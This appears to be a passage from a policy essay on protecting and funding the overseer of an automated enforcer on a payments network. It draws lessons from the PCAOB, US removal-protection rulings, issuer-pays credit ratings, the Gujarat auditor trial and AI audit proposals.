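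The counts also miss the opposite problem, an office that publishes as much as ever but avoids awkward subjects, though the evidence for this is thinner. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a critic of the administration, observed that few inspectors general had published investigations into alleged illegality or self-dealing in the administration's first nine months, and suggested that fear of retribution might be one reason. Investigations can easily take longer than that, so the small number published is weak evidence of avoidance. In NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, 11 current and former staff members said that newly appointed inspectors general had promoted the President and his appointees in ways that violated their offices' legal independence. Eleven people can't speak for every office, but the behavior they describe wouldn't show up in a count of reports.

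### How the PCAOB lost its protection

Congress originally protected PCAOB members by letting the SEC remove them only for cause, and everyone assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. A small audit firm that the board had inspected and criticised joined an advocacy group in challenging this arrangement, and they won five to four in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010).

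The two layers of protection failed because together they left the President unable to hold anyone responsible. If the board abused its powers, the President couldn't dismiss its members and had to ask the SEC to do it. The commissioners could reply that they saw no legal cause for removal, and the President couldn't dismiss them merely for reaching a different conclusion. With a single layer, the President could at least have held the commissioners to account for a board that they were free to dismiss. The Court struck out the inner layer and left the board's powers intact, so since 2010 the SEC has been able to remove members at will. The Court's decision relied on the commissioners' own protection from removal, which existed mainly by convention. As Gorsuch points out in *Slaughter*, the SEC's statute contains no formal protection for them.

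The SEC has used its freedom often. The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB's Erica Williams Resigns, to Leave Post Jul. 22* notes that the board's leadership changed under each of the two previous administrations, one Republican and one Democratic. Williams, the chair, left in July 2025 after SEC chairman Paul Atkins asked her to resign. The Journal of Accountancy's *Change at the top* reports that the SEC appointed four new members in January 2026, cutting short the tenures of two sitting members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects.

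In 2025 House Republicans backed a plan to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC, but it didn't become law. The SEC kept a separate board but cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and reduced the chairman's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the board expected to shrink from 864 staff to 817 by the end of the year.

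PCAOB enforcement fell in 2025, though the size of the drop depends on the comparison. The figures below come from *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, an annual count by the consultancy Cornerstone Research.

| | Average, 2020–2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All enforcement actions | 36 | 51 | 37 |
| Firms in auditing cases | 20 | 28 | 27 |
| Individuals in auditing cases | 21 | 25 | 12 |
| Penalties in auditing cases | $13.7 million | $35.5 million | $17.6 million |

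Actions fell by 27% from 2024 to 2025, and penalties fell by half. But 2024 was an exceptional year that also raises the five-year average. The average for 2020 to 2023 works out at about 32 actions and $8 million in penalties a year, and 2025 was above both. The Brattle Group's *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors* (2026) attributes the lower penalties on firms to the absence of very large settlements. The number of firms involved barely changed from 2024, while the number of individuals fell by half.

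Most of the 2025 cases were complete before Williams left in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026), so the annual totals mostly reflect the old leadership. For 2026 there is so far only a forecast, reported in Thomson Reuters' *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025*. The Brattle Group expected a sharper decline, with actions back at the levels of 2018 to 2021 and penalties perhaps 85% lower. The forecast extrapolates from the years before Williams, so it partly assumes the decline that a critic of the new board would want to prove.

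The SEC gave its reasons openly. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, which accompanied the budget vote, Atkins (2026) described the fee that funds the board as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers. He argued that the SEC must check the board's considerable power over audit firms, which could burden them excessively, and wanted the board to return to its core duties and drop needlessly complex rules. Atkins had also objected to the board's salaries in 2007, when he voted against its budget over them and said, "If we do not oversee those, nobody else can". That fairly describes the SEC's role, and a reviewing body that never cut a budget would be doing its job poorly.

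Critics doubted that the board needed correcting. In *Statement On The Departure Of PCAOB Chair Erica Y. Williams*, Crenshaw (2025), then an SEC commissioner, called the departure a "compelled resignation" and credited Williams with modernised standards, sharper inspections and fewer audit deficiencies. Another objection applies regardless of how well Williams did. If leaders expect to lose their jobs after each change of administration, audit firms can wait out a demanding board, and anyone at the board planning a three-year case can't be sure who will be in charge when it ends.

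The PCAOB's record is less troubling than that of the inspectors general in one respect, because the board doesn't inspect the SEC. The SEC imposed its own priorities on an overseer of private firms, which is roughly what Roberts thinks elected governments should do. On the payments network, the equivalent would be a public regulator replacing the overseer's head, and it would be much worse if the operator did so.

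### What US law still allows

After *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and probably the members of dozens of similar commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies the powers that mattered to the ruling as writing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in the government's name. The ruling would probably also cover a federal overseer that could fine the operator of an automated enforcer or order it to stop.

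Several designs are still possible, or at least have not been ruled out. The majority accepted that Congress may create independent bodies that exercise no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An overseer that only inspects and publishes, and that works for Congress as GAO does, would therefore be much easier to defend in court than one that gives orders.

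On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and upheld removal protection for its governors. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as a narrow one, which found that the administration had failed to let the governor answer the accusations against her. The exception rests on a tradition that goes back to the first national banks, so a new overseer of AI systems would be unlikely to qualify for it.

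It is uncertain whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior appointed by the President, from removal. Older rulings let Congress protect some of them, and *Slaughter* did not directly address the question. A case brought by two immigration judges whom the Justice Department dismissed may test it. In June 2026 a federal appeals court agreed to have all its judges hear the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). *Slaughter* also did not decide whether Congress may require notice and reasons for removals it does not forbid, as it does for inspectors general.

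Congress can also regulate how an agency acts instead of who sits on it. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorums, which stop an agency from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes, which can force the President's party to win over at least one other member. Both restrain an enforcer well, but they can backfire when applied to an overseer. If a five-member board needs four members present to act, a president can shut it down by dismissing two and nominating no replacements, which might be what the body under scrutiny wants.

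A better version would put the consequence of a vacancy on the enforcing agency. Congress could require a person to approve every penalty once the agency's overseer has gone 30 days without a working head or board. A president could still dismiss the overseer, but after 30 days the agency could not issue automated penalties until a successor took office. No court has tested such a rule, but it resembles the procedural conditions that Congress already places on agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of such conditions when they apply generally.

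### A dismissal that a court annulled

Legal protection against removal has worked elsewhere. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau barred the governor of the country's central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from carrying out his duties because it suspected him of taking a bribe. EU law allows a member state to remove its central bank governor only if that person no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. Rimšēvičs and the European Central Bank challenged the ban at the EU's Court of Justice, which annulled it in 2019 because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct.

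The central banker's case raised the same legal problem as the American lawsuit, although a central banker doesn't oversee enforcers. It ended better for two reasons. The Latvian authorities had to satisfy judges outside their own state, and those judges could cancel the removal itself. In the American case, Reyes could find a violation but saw no point in reversing the dismissal, since the law let the President repeat it properly.

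The Latvian case also shows a drawback of protecting officials from removal. The EU judges decided that a government must produce its evidence before it removes an independent official, and this rule will sometimes keep a guilty one in place. They did not clear Rimšēvičs of bribery, and in 2023 a trial court in Latvia convicted him of it.

### Who should control the payments network's overseer

On the payments network, the operator's chief executive commands the enforcer. The chief executive should not be able to decide alone who heads the overseer, how long that person stays or how much the overseer can spend. If a government agency ran the system, the same would apply to the minister or agency head in charge. Whoever runs the enforcer may still give an opinion on these decisions, because they often know best when an overseer is wasting people's time.

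*Slaughter* concerns officials who exercise the President's power, so it doesn't prevent a private network from writing strong protection into its rules and contracts. One workable set of terms would be:

| Decision | Rule for the payments network's overseer |
|---|---|
| Appointment | A public financial regulator nominates; a council of agent owners must agree |
| Term | Six years, once only |
| Removal | For stated cause, after published reasons; an outside tribunal can reverse it |
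| Budget | Fixed for three years at a time; no cuts within a period |
| Vacancy | A deputy takes over; after 30 days without either, a person must approve every suspension |

The vacancy rule matters most. Proper human review would need about 620 people, so the operator would have a strong reason to want the post filled. But the rule could also tempt owners who profit from breaches to refuse every nominee to slow enforcement, and the deputy is there to guard against this. The budget rule leaves open who funds the overseer, which matters as much as who can cut the budget.

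These terms take power away from people whom voters can remove. A government might win an election by promising tougher enforcement, then face an overseer nominated by the previous government's regulator, with up to six years left to serve. If that overseer could set the detection threshold, it might insist on the stricter threshold, which catches only 20% of breaches and would leave about 8,000 a day unpunished.

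Most of this problem is avoidable if elected officials, or a regulator who answers to them, keep the decisions about values: what the rules forbid, how heavy the penalties are and how many false alarms are tolerable. The protected overseer would measure what the system does, publish the results and report any breach of those limits. In the US, this division would also keep a public overseer's role closer to the investigative work that *Slaughter* seems not to affect. But the operator can ignore an overseer that can only report, as agencies sometimes ignore inspectors general.

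The public is still harmed whenever the overseer is slow, biased or bad at the job. These failings are hard to prove as misconduct, and no election would replace the overseer before the term ends.

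## Keeping the party being judged from choosing and paying its judge

The payments network's overseer now has a budget that nobody can cut for three years, but someone still has to fund it. The operator is the obvious payer, since it runs the system and gains when people trust it. It would probably also expect to choose the firm that tests the system, much as a borrower chooses the agency that rates its debt. The ratings industry's long and expensive experience shows how this arrangement can distort judgments, and a randomised trial among polluting factories in India provides unusually good evidence on how to change it.

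### How borrowers came to choose their raters

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors who wanted to know which bonds were safe. In 1970 Moody's began charging borrowers instead, and S&P followed in 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the borrower chooses the agency and pays its fee. The usual explanation is that photocopiers gave investors little reason to buy ratings they could copy from someone else.

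Issuer-pays has advantages. The public sees the ratings for free, and a borrower may show confidential accounts to an agency it has hired. PPI's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a think-tank paper, compares issuer-pays with investor-pays and government-sponsored ratings and finds that issuer-pays gives the market a stronger and less biased signal, despite the conflict of interest. Investors also have a stake in the ratings, since a fund that already owns a bond loses money if the agency downgrades it.

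Before the 2008 crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could shop for a favorable rating by showing a deal to several agencies, learning roughly what rating each would give, and hiring the most generous. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, presented a Senate subcommittee's investigation of Moody's and S&P and compared the arrangement to one party in a court case paying the judge's salary. In one email, an S&P analyst complained of having to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share" (both are riskier kinds of mortgage). In another, a Merrill Lynch banker accepted Moody's fee on the assumption that the agency would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis was independent of its fees. That may have been sincere, but the banker evidently thought the fee and the rating could be negotiated together.

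Shopping for a judge can mislead people even if every judge is honest. Suppose the payments network's operator wants to advertise a false alarm rate of 0.2% or less, when the true rate is 0.5%. It hires an assessor, an outside firm that runs 1,000 honest transactions through the system and counts how many are flagged. On average the assessor will count five, but about 12% of such tests will find two or fewer by luck. If the operator commissions five tests and publishes only the best, its chance of getting a result it can advertise is 1 − 0.876⁵, or about 48%. Testing 100,000 transactions would remove nearly all of the luck, but the operator could still shop among assessors with different methods. Requiring the operator to announce every test beforehand and publish every result would deal with both problems.

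### When the law relies on a private verdict

US laws and regulations used credit ratings as thresholds, so a generous rating did more damage than it would have done as advice alone. Ratings helped determine how much capital a bank had to hold, and some pension funds could not buy anything below "investment grade", the top four letter grades. Under bank rules from 2001, $100 of a triple-A mortgage security required $1.60 of capital, while $100 of a BBB one required $8. A bank could therefore hold five times as much of the triple-A security with the same capital, which made a triple-A rating very valuable to the seller.

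Legal reliance on ratings also makes it harder for investors to ignore a bad agency. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that ratings could move markets even if they conveyed no information about credit risk, because regulations and mandates steer what investors buy. Investors who must buy triple-A securities need the label whether or not the agency deserves its reputation. Regulators trusted the label too. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro admitted that many of them, including the SEC, had wrongly assumed that triple-A securities would remain easy to sell, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*.

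Thresholds also encourage banks to design securities that only just pass. To create a mortgage security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and divides the income into slices called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, and the lower ones absorb the early losses. The bank can adjust the size of the top tranche until it just qualifies for triple-A. If the rating agency's model is slightly too optimistic, the error then affects every deal designed to pass narrowly. Banks multiplied the effect by pooling tranches from many deals and dividing them again to create collateralised debt obligations (CDOs).

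### What happened to the top ratings

Between 2002 and 2007, issuers sold about $3.2 trillion of mortgage-backed securities, the great majority rated triple-A, according to Demos, a think tank. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured securities in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been triple-A. By April 2010, according to Levin, 93% of the triple-A subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 91% of those from 2007 had fallen to junk status. A triple-A rating had historically meant an expected loss of less than 0.05%.

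The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies as judges of risk, and that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies" (conclusions reproduced in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report*, Calculated Risk, 2011). The Senate subcommittee went further and alleged that the agencies' mass downgrades had set off the collapse, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. S&P replied that its downgrades reflected the deterioration in the market and did not cause it.

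PPI defends the ratings by pointing out that, even among mortgage securities and CDOs, lower-rated ones defaulted more often over ten years. This is compatible with the Senate's figures, because the agencies could rank securities in roughly the right order and still rate far too many of them triple-A. A rule that refers to triple-A depends on where that cutoff falls. An automated enforcer can fail in the same way. The payments network's system might rank transactions very well from innocent to suspicious while 84% of its suspensions are wrong because the threshold is in the wrong place.

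The collapse also doesn't show how much damage the fees did. Levin lists other causes, including fraud by borrowers and lenders, understaffed agencies, and models with almost no data on the new kinds of mortgage. An agency that charged investors might have made many of the same mistakes. The way the agencies handled corrections is stronger evidence of a commercial motive. In July 2006 S&P adopted a stricter model for mortgage securities, which required 40% more protection against losses for BBB subprime tranches, but did not apply it to the securities it had already rated. Levin argues that retesting them would probably have led to downgrades and angry customers. The payments network's operator would face the same temptation whenever it installed a more accurate version of its system, because rerunning old cases would reveal how many agents the previous version had wrongly suspended.

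### Isolating the effect of payment

A cleaner test would have agencies rate the same bonds under both arrangements, and something close to this happened in July 1974, when S&P switched from charging investors to charging borrowers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When Moody's charged borrowers and S&P still charged investors, Moody's ratings were higher. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't explain why the gap closed.

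On average, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. This lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of around $51 million. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably earned S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Another possible explanation for the higher ratings is that a borrower that pays an agency may tell it more, and good private news would justify a higher rating. Economists who favour this explanation note that issuer-pays ratings became better at predicting default after the change, relative to investor-pays ratings. The pattern across bonds doesn't show which explanation is right, because the issuers with the most to gain from a better rating also had the most reason to share private information. Both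 could be right, in which case ratings became both more informative and somewhat too generous.

Evidence from the mortgage boom favours the less kind explanation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two comparisons. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

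Similar effects appear outside finance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in many fields. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose lenient ones. Emissions-testing stations passed more cars that should have failed when they had more opportunities to sell the customer other services. Consultants who also offered chief executives other services recommended higher salaries for them.

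A bias of a fifth of a rating category is modest, and it can't be blamed for the whole 2008 financial crisis. But the agencies probably had less incentive to inflate ratings in 1974 than in the years before the crisis. Between 2002 and 2007, the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion to over $6 billion a year, mostly from complex securities, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its next deal to another.

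### Repairs that left the fee in place

After the crisis, US lawmakers required the SEC to examine the rating agencies every year and ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their own rules. The second reform didn't bind state insurance regulators, which is one reason ratings still count towards insurers' capital. Neither reform changed who pays the rating agencies. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act had done little about the conflict of interest, and that the Senate subcommittee wanted the SEC to rank agencies by accuracy. Former congressman Paul Kanjorski, who helped write the Act's section on ratings, called the change "minuscule" in the Center for Public Integrity's *Credit rating industry dodges reforms despite role in financial meltdown* (2014).

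An earlier reform aimed to stop borrowers from shopping for favorable ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront, as Duflo and colleagues note. An agency paid before it reveals its rating has less to lose from a harsh one, but the borrower still chooses which agency to hire next time.

The most ambitious proposal was an amendment by Senator Al Franken, which the Senate approved 64 to 35 in May 2010. Borrowers would still have paid for ratings, but a board under the SEC, made up mostly of investors, would have chosen which agency gave each structured security its first rating. The board could have assigned agencies by lottery, by rotation or based on their past performance.

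House and Senate negotiators removed the assignment board from the final law and told the SEC to study the idea first, leaving it free to decide that no such system was necessary. SEC staff finished the study in December 2012 without endorsing assignment and recommended a public roundtable, which took place the following May. The SEC did not create the board. Opponents had argued that a rating agency with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assignment for a government endorsement. The first objection is serious if assignment is the only change. The second also has some merit, since excessive trust in ratings was half of the original problem.

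Europe chose direct supervision of rating agencies by ESMA, which began in 2011. In 2013 it added some limits on how borrowers hire and pay agencies, though borrowers still choose them. A borrower must hire at least two agencies to rate a structured security. For securities made from other securitised debt, it must change agency after four years at most. Fees must reflect costs and can't discriminate between customers.

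Conflicts of interest have continued to surface at rating agencies in the US and Europe. In 2022 S&P agreed to pay $20 million to settle SEC charges that its commercial staff had pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage deal in 2017. ESMA fined Moody's €3.7 million in 2021 and Scope, a German agency, €2.2 million in 2024 for breaching its conflict-of-interest rules. These cases show that supervisors catch some breaches, but not how often analysts give good customers the benefit of the doubt without any pressure that an examiner could find in an email.

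### The Gujarat trial

Duflo and colleagues tested a much more thorough change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must hire an auditor each year. The auditor measures the plant's emissions in three seasons and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row.

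These safeguards had achieved very little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of readings were over it. Auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there.

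The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which covered the cost of an honest audit and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds in advance.
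- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The results below come from the end of the second year, when engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
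| Particle readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within limits, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the gap between 39% and 14% in the first two rows suggests that some auditors were still making up numbers. The fall is unlikely to be due to better auditors joining the reformed scheme, because some firms worked under both systems at once, and those same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within limits at the plants in the scheme. Extra income alone is also unlikely to have made auditors honest, since a firm could have spent that income on better work everywhere.

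About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the scheme than in the comparison group, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. If the regulator had ignored the reports, honest audits would probably have reduced pollution very little.

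Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the separate effects of random assignment, the common pool and repeat checks can't be determined from the trial. The sample was too small to test each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could add a bribe to an auditor's fixed fee if nobody checked the work, and repeat checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win business.

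The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, and something else could have changed that season. Tentative evidence suggests the repeat checks mattered too, since auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old system when engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients.

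The researchers raised the money for the common pool themselves, so the trial didn't test whether plants would accept a levy to fund it. Two years may also be too short for plants and auditors to find ways around a lottery.

### Who audits AI systems

Raji and colleagues drew on this evidence in 2022, when most proposals for auditing AI had companies audit themselves or hire an auditor. They describe audits of two hiring-software companies. Pymetrics helped frame its auditors' questions, and HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and the publicity about the results. They argue that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and controls access, and the findings have few consequences. They recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor.

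Four years later this was still mostly a proposal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used their confidential information. It recommends standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body like the PCAOB to supervise them. Contract terms are the easiest of these measures to introduce, but Gujarat's safeguards also seemed sensible, and they failed while plants hired their own auditors.

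### The vendor, the operator and the banks

On the payments network, the vendor that sells the system could have a conflict of interest if it earns a fee for every suspension. Fixing the false alarms by moving to the stricter threshold would cut suspensions from 59,450 a day to 2,999, and the vendor would lose 95% of its income from those fees. A flat fee, or a small charge for each transaction scanned, would remove the incentive to keep the looser threshold.

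The operator also has reasons to want a lenient assessor, since a bad report would upset customers and might bring in the regulator. The Gujarat package could be applied here fairly directly. The public regulator that nominates the overseer's head could keep a list of accredited assessors and pick one at random for each assessment, at a fixed fee that covers thorough work. The overseer would then repeat a random 20% of the assessor's case reviews. If an assessor reviewed 1,000 suspensions and falsely approved ten, the 200 repeats would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing all ten, so they would usually detect even a little dishonesty.

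The Gujarat bonus averaged an auditor's errors across pollutants, so overstating one could cancel out understating another. The formula for assessors should instead count every error, so that approving one wrong suspension and rejecting one correct suspension counts as two mistakes.

The harder problem is finding enough qualified assessors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and more wanted to join the scheme than it needed. If only three firms can competently assess the network's system, the operator can try to win favor with all three, for example by offering them consulting work. The accreditation terms should therefore ban assessors from selling anything else to the operator or the vendor. This might shrink the list further at first, because the people who understand these systems best are often paid by the companies that build them.

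Banks could then give a suspension the force that regulators once gave to triple-A ratings. If a bank closed the account of every owner whose agent the network suspends, about 84% of those closures would be based on a mistake. In a similar situation, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA that a credit score is itself a decision when lenders draw heavily on it. The network could at least require recipients of its suspension list to agree to check the underlying transactions before acting, and it could publish its false alarm rate with the list. Some banks would still follow the list blindly to save money, so the overseer should periodically ask them how often they depart from it.

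### Who should pay the overseer

The fee models differ in who chooses the judge as well as in who pays.

| Fee model | Example | Who chooses the judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judged party pays | Credit ratings | The judged party | Lenient judges win more business |
| Users of the verdict pay | S&P before 1974 | Each user | Others copy the verdict; users have stakes of their own |
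| A common pool pays a flat fee | Gujarat trial | A lottery | Little reason to work hard without repeat checks |
| A compulsory levy pays | PCAOB | The SEC | Payers lobby to shrink the total |

The PCAOB's levy falls on public companies and on broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. Companies pay in proportion to their market value, except for very small ones, which pay nothing. Broker-dealers pay according to their capital. A company can't withhold its share over an inspection it disliked, and an audit firm generally may not give a clean opinion to a company whose payment is overdue. But the levy funds only the overseer. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, although the law requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, rather than the managers whose accounts the auditor will check.

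The funding of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) shows that choosing a supervisor can matter more than paying for one. The credit rating agencies ESMA supervises pay for much of that work through compulsory fees, but they can't switch to a more lenient supervisor. By contrast, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described "a race to the weakest supervisor" before 2008, when the US government let banks and other financial firms pick their preferred regulators.

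For the payments network, a levy on transactions seems the best fit. If the overseer costs 20 million a year, including its assessors, the levy on 10 million transactions a day would be about 0.0055 each. Owners would pay in proportion to their use of the network, and the operator would collect the money but could not withhold it. Honest owners would bear nearly all the cost, but they also suffer all the wrongful suspensions. The regulator should set the rate for the same three years as the budget, with a reserve in case traffic falls.

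Fines shouldn't fund the overseer. Congress requires the PCAOB to spend the penalties it collects on scholarships for accounting students, so the board can't enlarge its budget by punishing more firms. If the network's overseer can fine the operator, the money could go to owners whose agents the system wrongly suspended.

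## Inspecting the enforcer's work

An overseer with a secure budget can still learn very little if the operator chooses what the overseer sees. The payments network's operator could hand over a hundred correct, well-documented suspensions from a day when its system made 49,950 wrong ones. The PCAOB, which has inspected audit firms since 2003, doesn't let them choose any of the work it inspects. Its methods are a good starting point for inspecting an automated enforcer, though one large firm found a way to get around them.

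### From selection to comment form

More than 1,600 audit firms are registered with the PCAOB. In 2024 its staff inspected over 230 of them and reviewed more than 900 audit engagements, according to its *Investor Bulletin* (2025). The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* sets out the inspection steps, which are the same for every firm.

The inspectors first choose which audits to review, most of them because something about the company or the audit firm suggests a higher risk of error, and some at random. They usually choose the most recently completed audits and read only part of each, concentrating on the most complex areas and those where they often find faults.

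For each area, inspectors read the work papers, which are the auditors' record of what they tested and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. If something looks wrong, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they still see a problem, they send the firm a comment form, and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to put the fault in its report. A reported fault isn't a ruling that the firm broke the law, but inspectors can refer serious matters to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC.

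Inspectors also examine the firm's quality control system, the policies meant to prevent bad audits. They look at how the firm pays and disciplines its partners, which clients it accepts, and how it uses work by its foreign affiliates. They may also compare their findings on an audit with those of the firm's internal reviewers. An overseer could easily copy this last check. If the payments network's operator has a team that reviews suspensions, the overseer can review some of the same cases and see what the team missed.

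### Deloitte's 2025 inspection

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), published in May, covers 64 audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. A "target team", which studies current risks across firms, chose four of them. The inspectors concluded that Deloitte had signed its opinion without enough evidence in three of the 64 audits. The PCAOB lists such cases in Part I.A of its reports.

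| How the PCAOB chose the audit | Audits reviewed | Audits in Part I.A |
|---|---|---|
| By risk | 48 | 3 |
| At random | 12 | 0 |
| By the target team | 4 | 0 |

The report identifies each company only by a letter and an industry. At Issuer A, which sells consumer staples, the auditors didn't test any controls over whether some business units recorded sales at the right prices. They relied on those controls to decide how many sales to check, so they checked too few. At Issuer B, a materials company, the auditors had identified a risk of fraud in revenue but used the company's own report on customer discounts without testing its accuracy. They also had no reasonable basis for their assumptions about unpaid bills. At Issuer C, a financial company, they tested controls that depended on contract dates but didn't test any controls over the dates. None of these faults led to a corrected opinion.

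Part I.B lists lesser breaches of the standards, such as an audit in which nobody asked the company's audit committee about fraud risks. Part I.C covers independence. In 62 audits, the inspectors found ten cases of services that the client's audit committee hadn't approved in advance. Deloitte itself reported 110 possible breaches of the independence rules over 12 months, including 34 that involved investments in companies it audits. Deloitte's count covers far more clients than the inspectors' sample, so the totals aren't comparable, but an overseer relying only on its own sample would have missed most of these cases.

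The clean result for the 12 random audits is weak evidence that serious faults are rare. If 22% of all Deloitte's audits had a serious fault, 12 random picks would still all be clean about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). The 48 risk-based picks can't provide an overall rate, because the inspectors chose audits they thought more likely to have faults. Their criteria don't seem to have helped them find faults in 2023, when 9 of the 42 risk-based picks and 3 of the other 14 had serious faults, or 21% of each group.

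### Criticisms that stay secret

Any criticisms of the firm's quality control system go in Part II of the report. The law forbids the PCAOB to publish them unless the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months, so readers of the public version can't tell whether the inspectors criticized Deloitte's system.

This rule gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problem, and perhaps to discuss it more frankly. But companies choosing an auditor don't learn about a flaw while it can still affect them, and they often wait much longer than 12 months. The board has historically taken between four months and three years after the deadline to decide whether a firm has done enough, according to slides that PCAOB staff prepared for an advisory group and that the board has not endorsed (PCAOB, 2026). In the slides' example, inspectors criticise a firm in a March 2026 report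 on audits of 2024 accounts, and the firm has until March 2027 to respond. At the historical pace, the public would hear about an unfixed flaw between July 2027 and March 2030.

### What inspection changes

Some foreign governments have barred the PCAOB from inspecting audit firms in their countries, even firms whose clients sell shares in the US. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the auditors open to inspection were better to start with.

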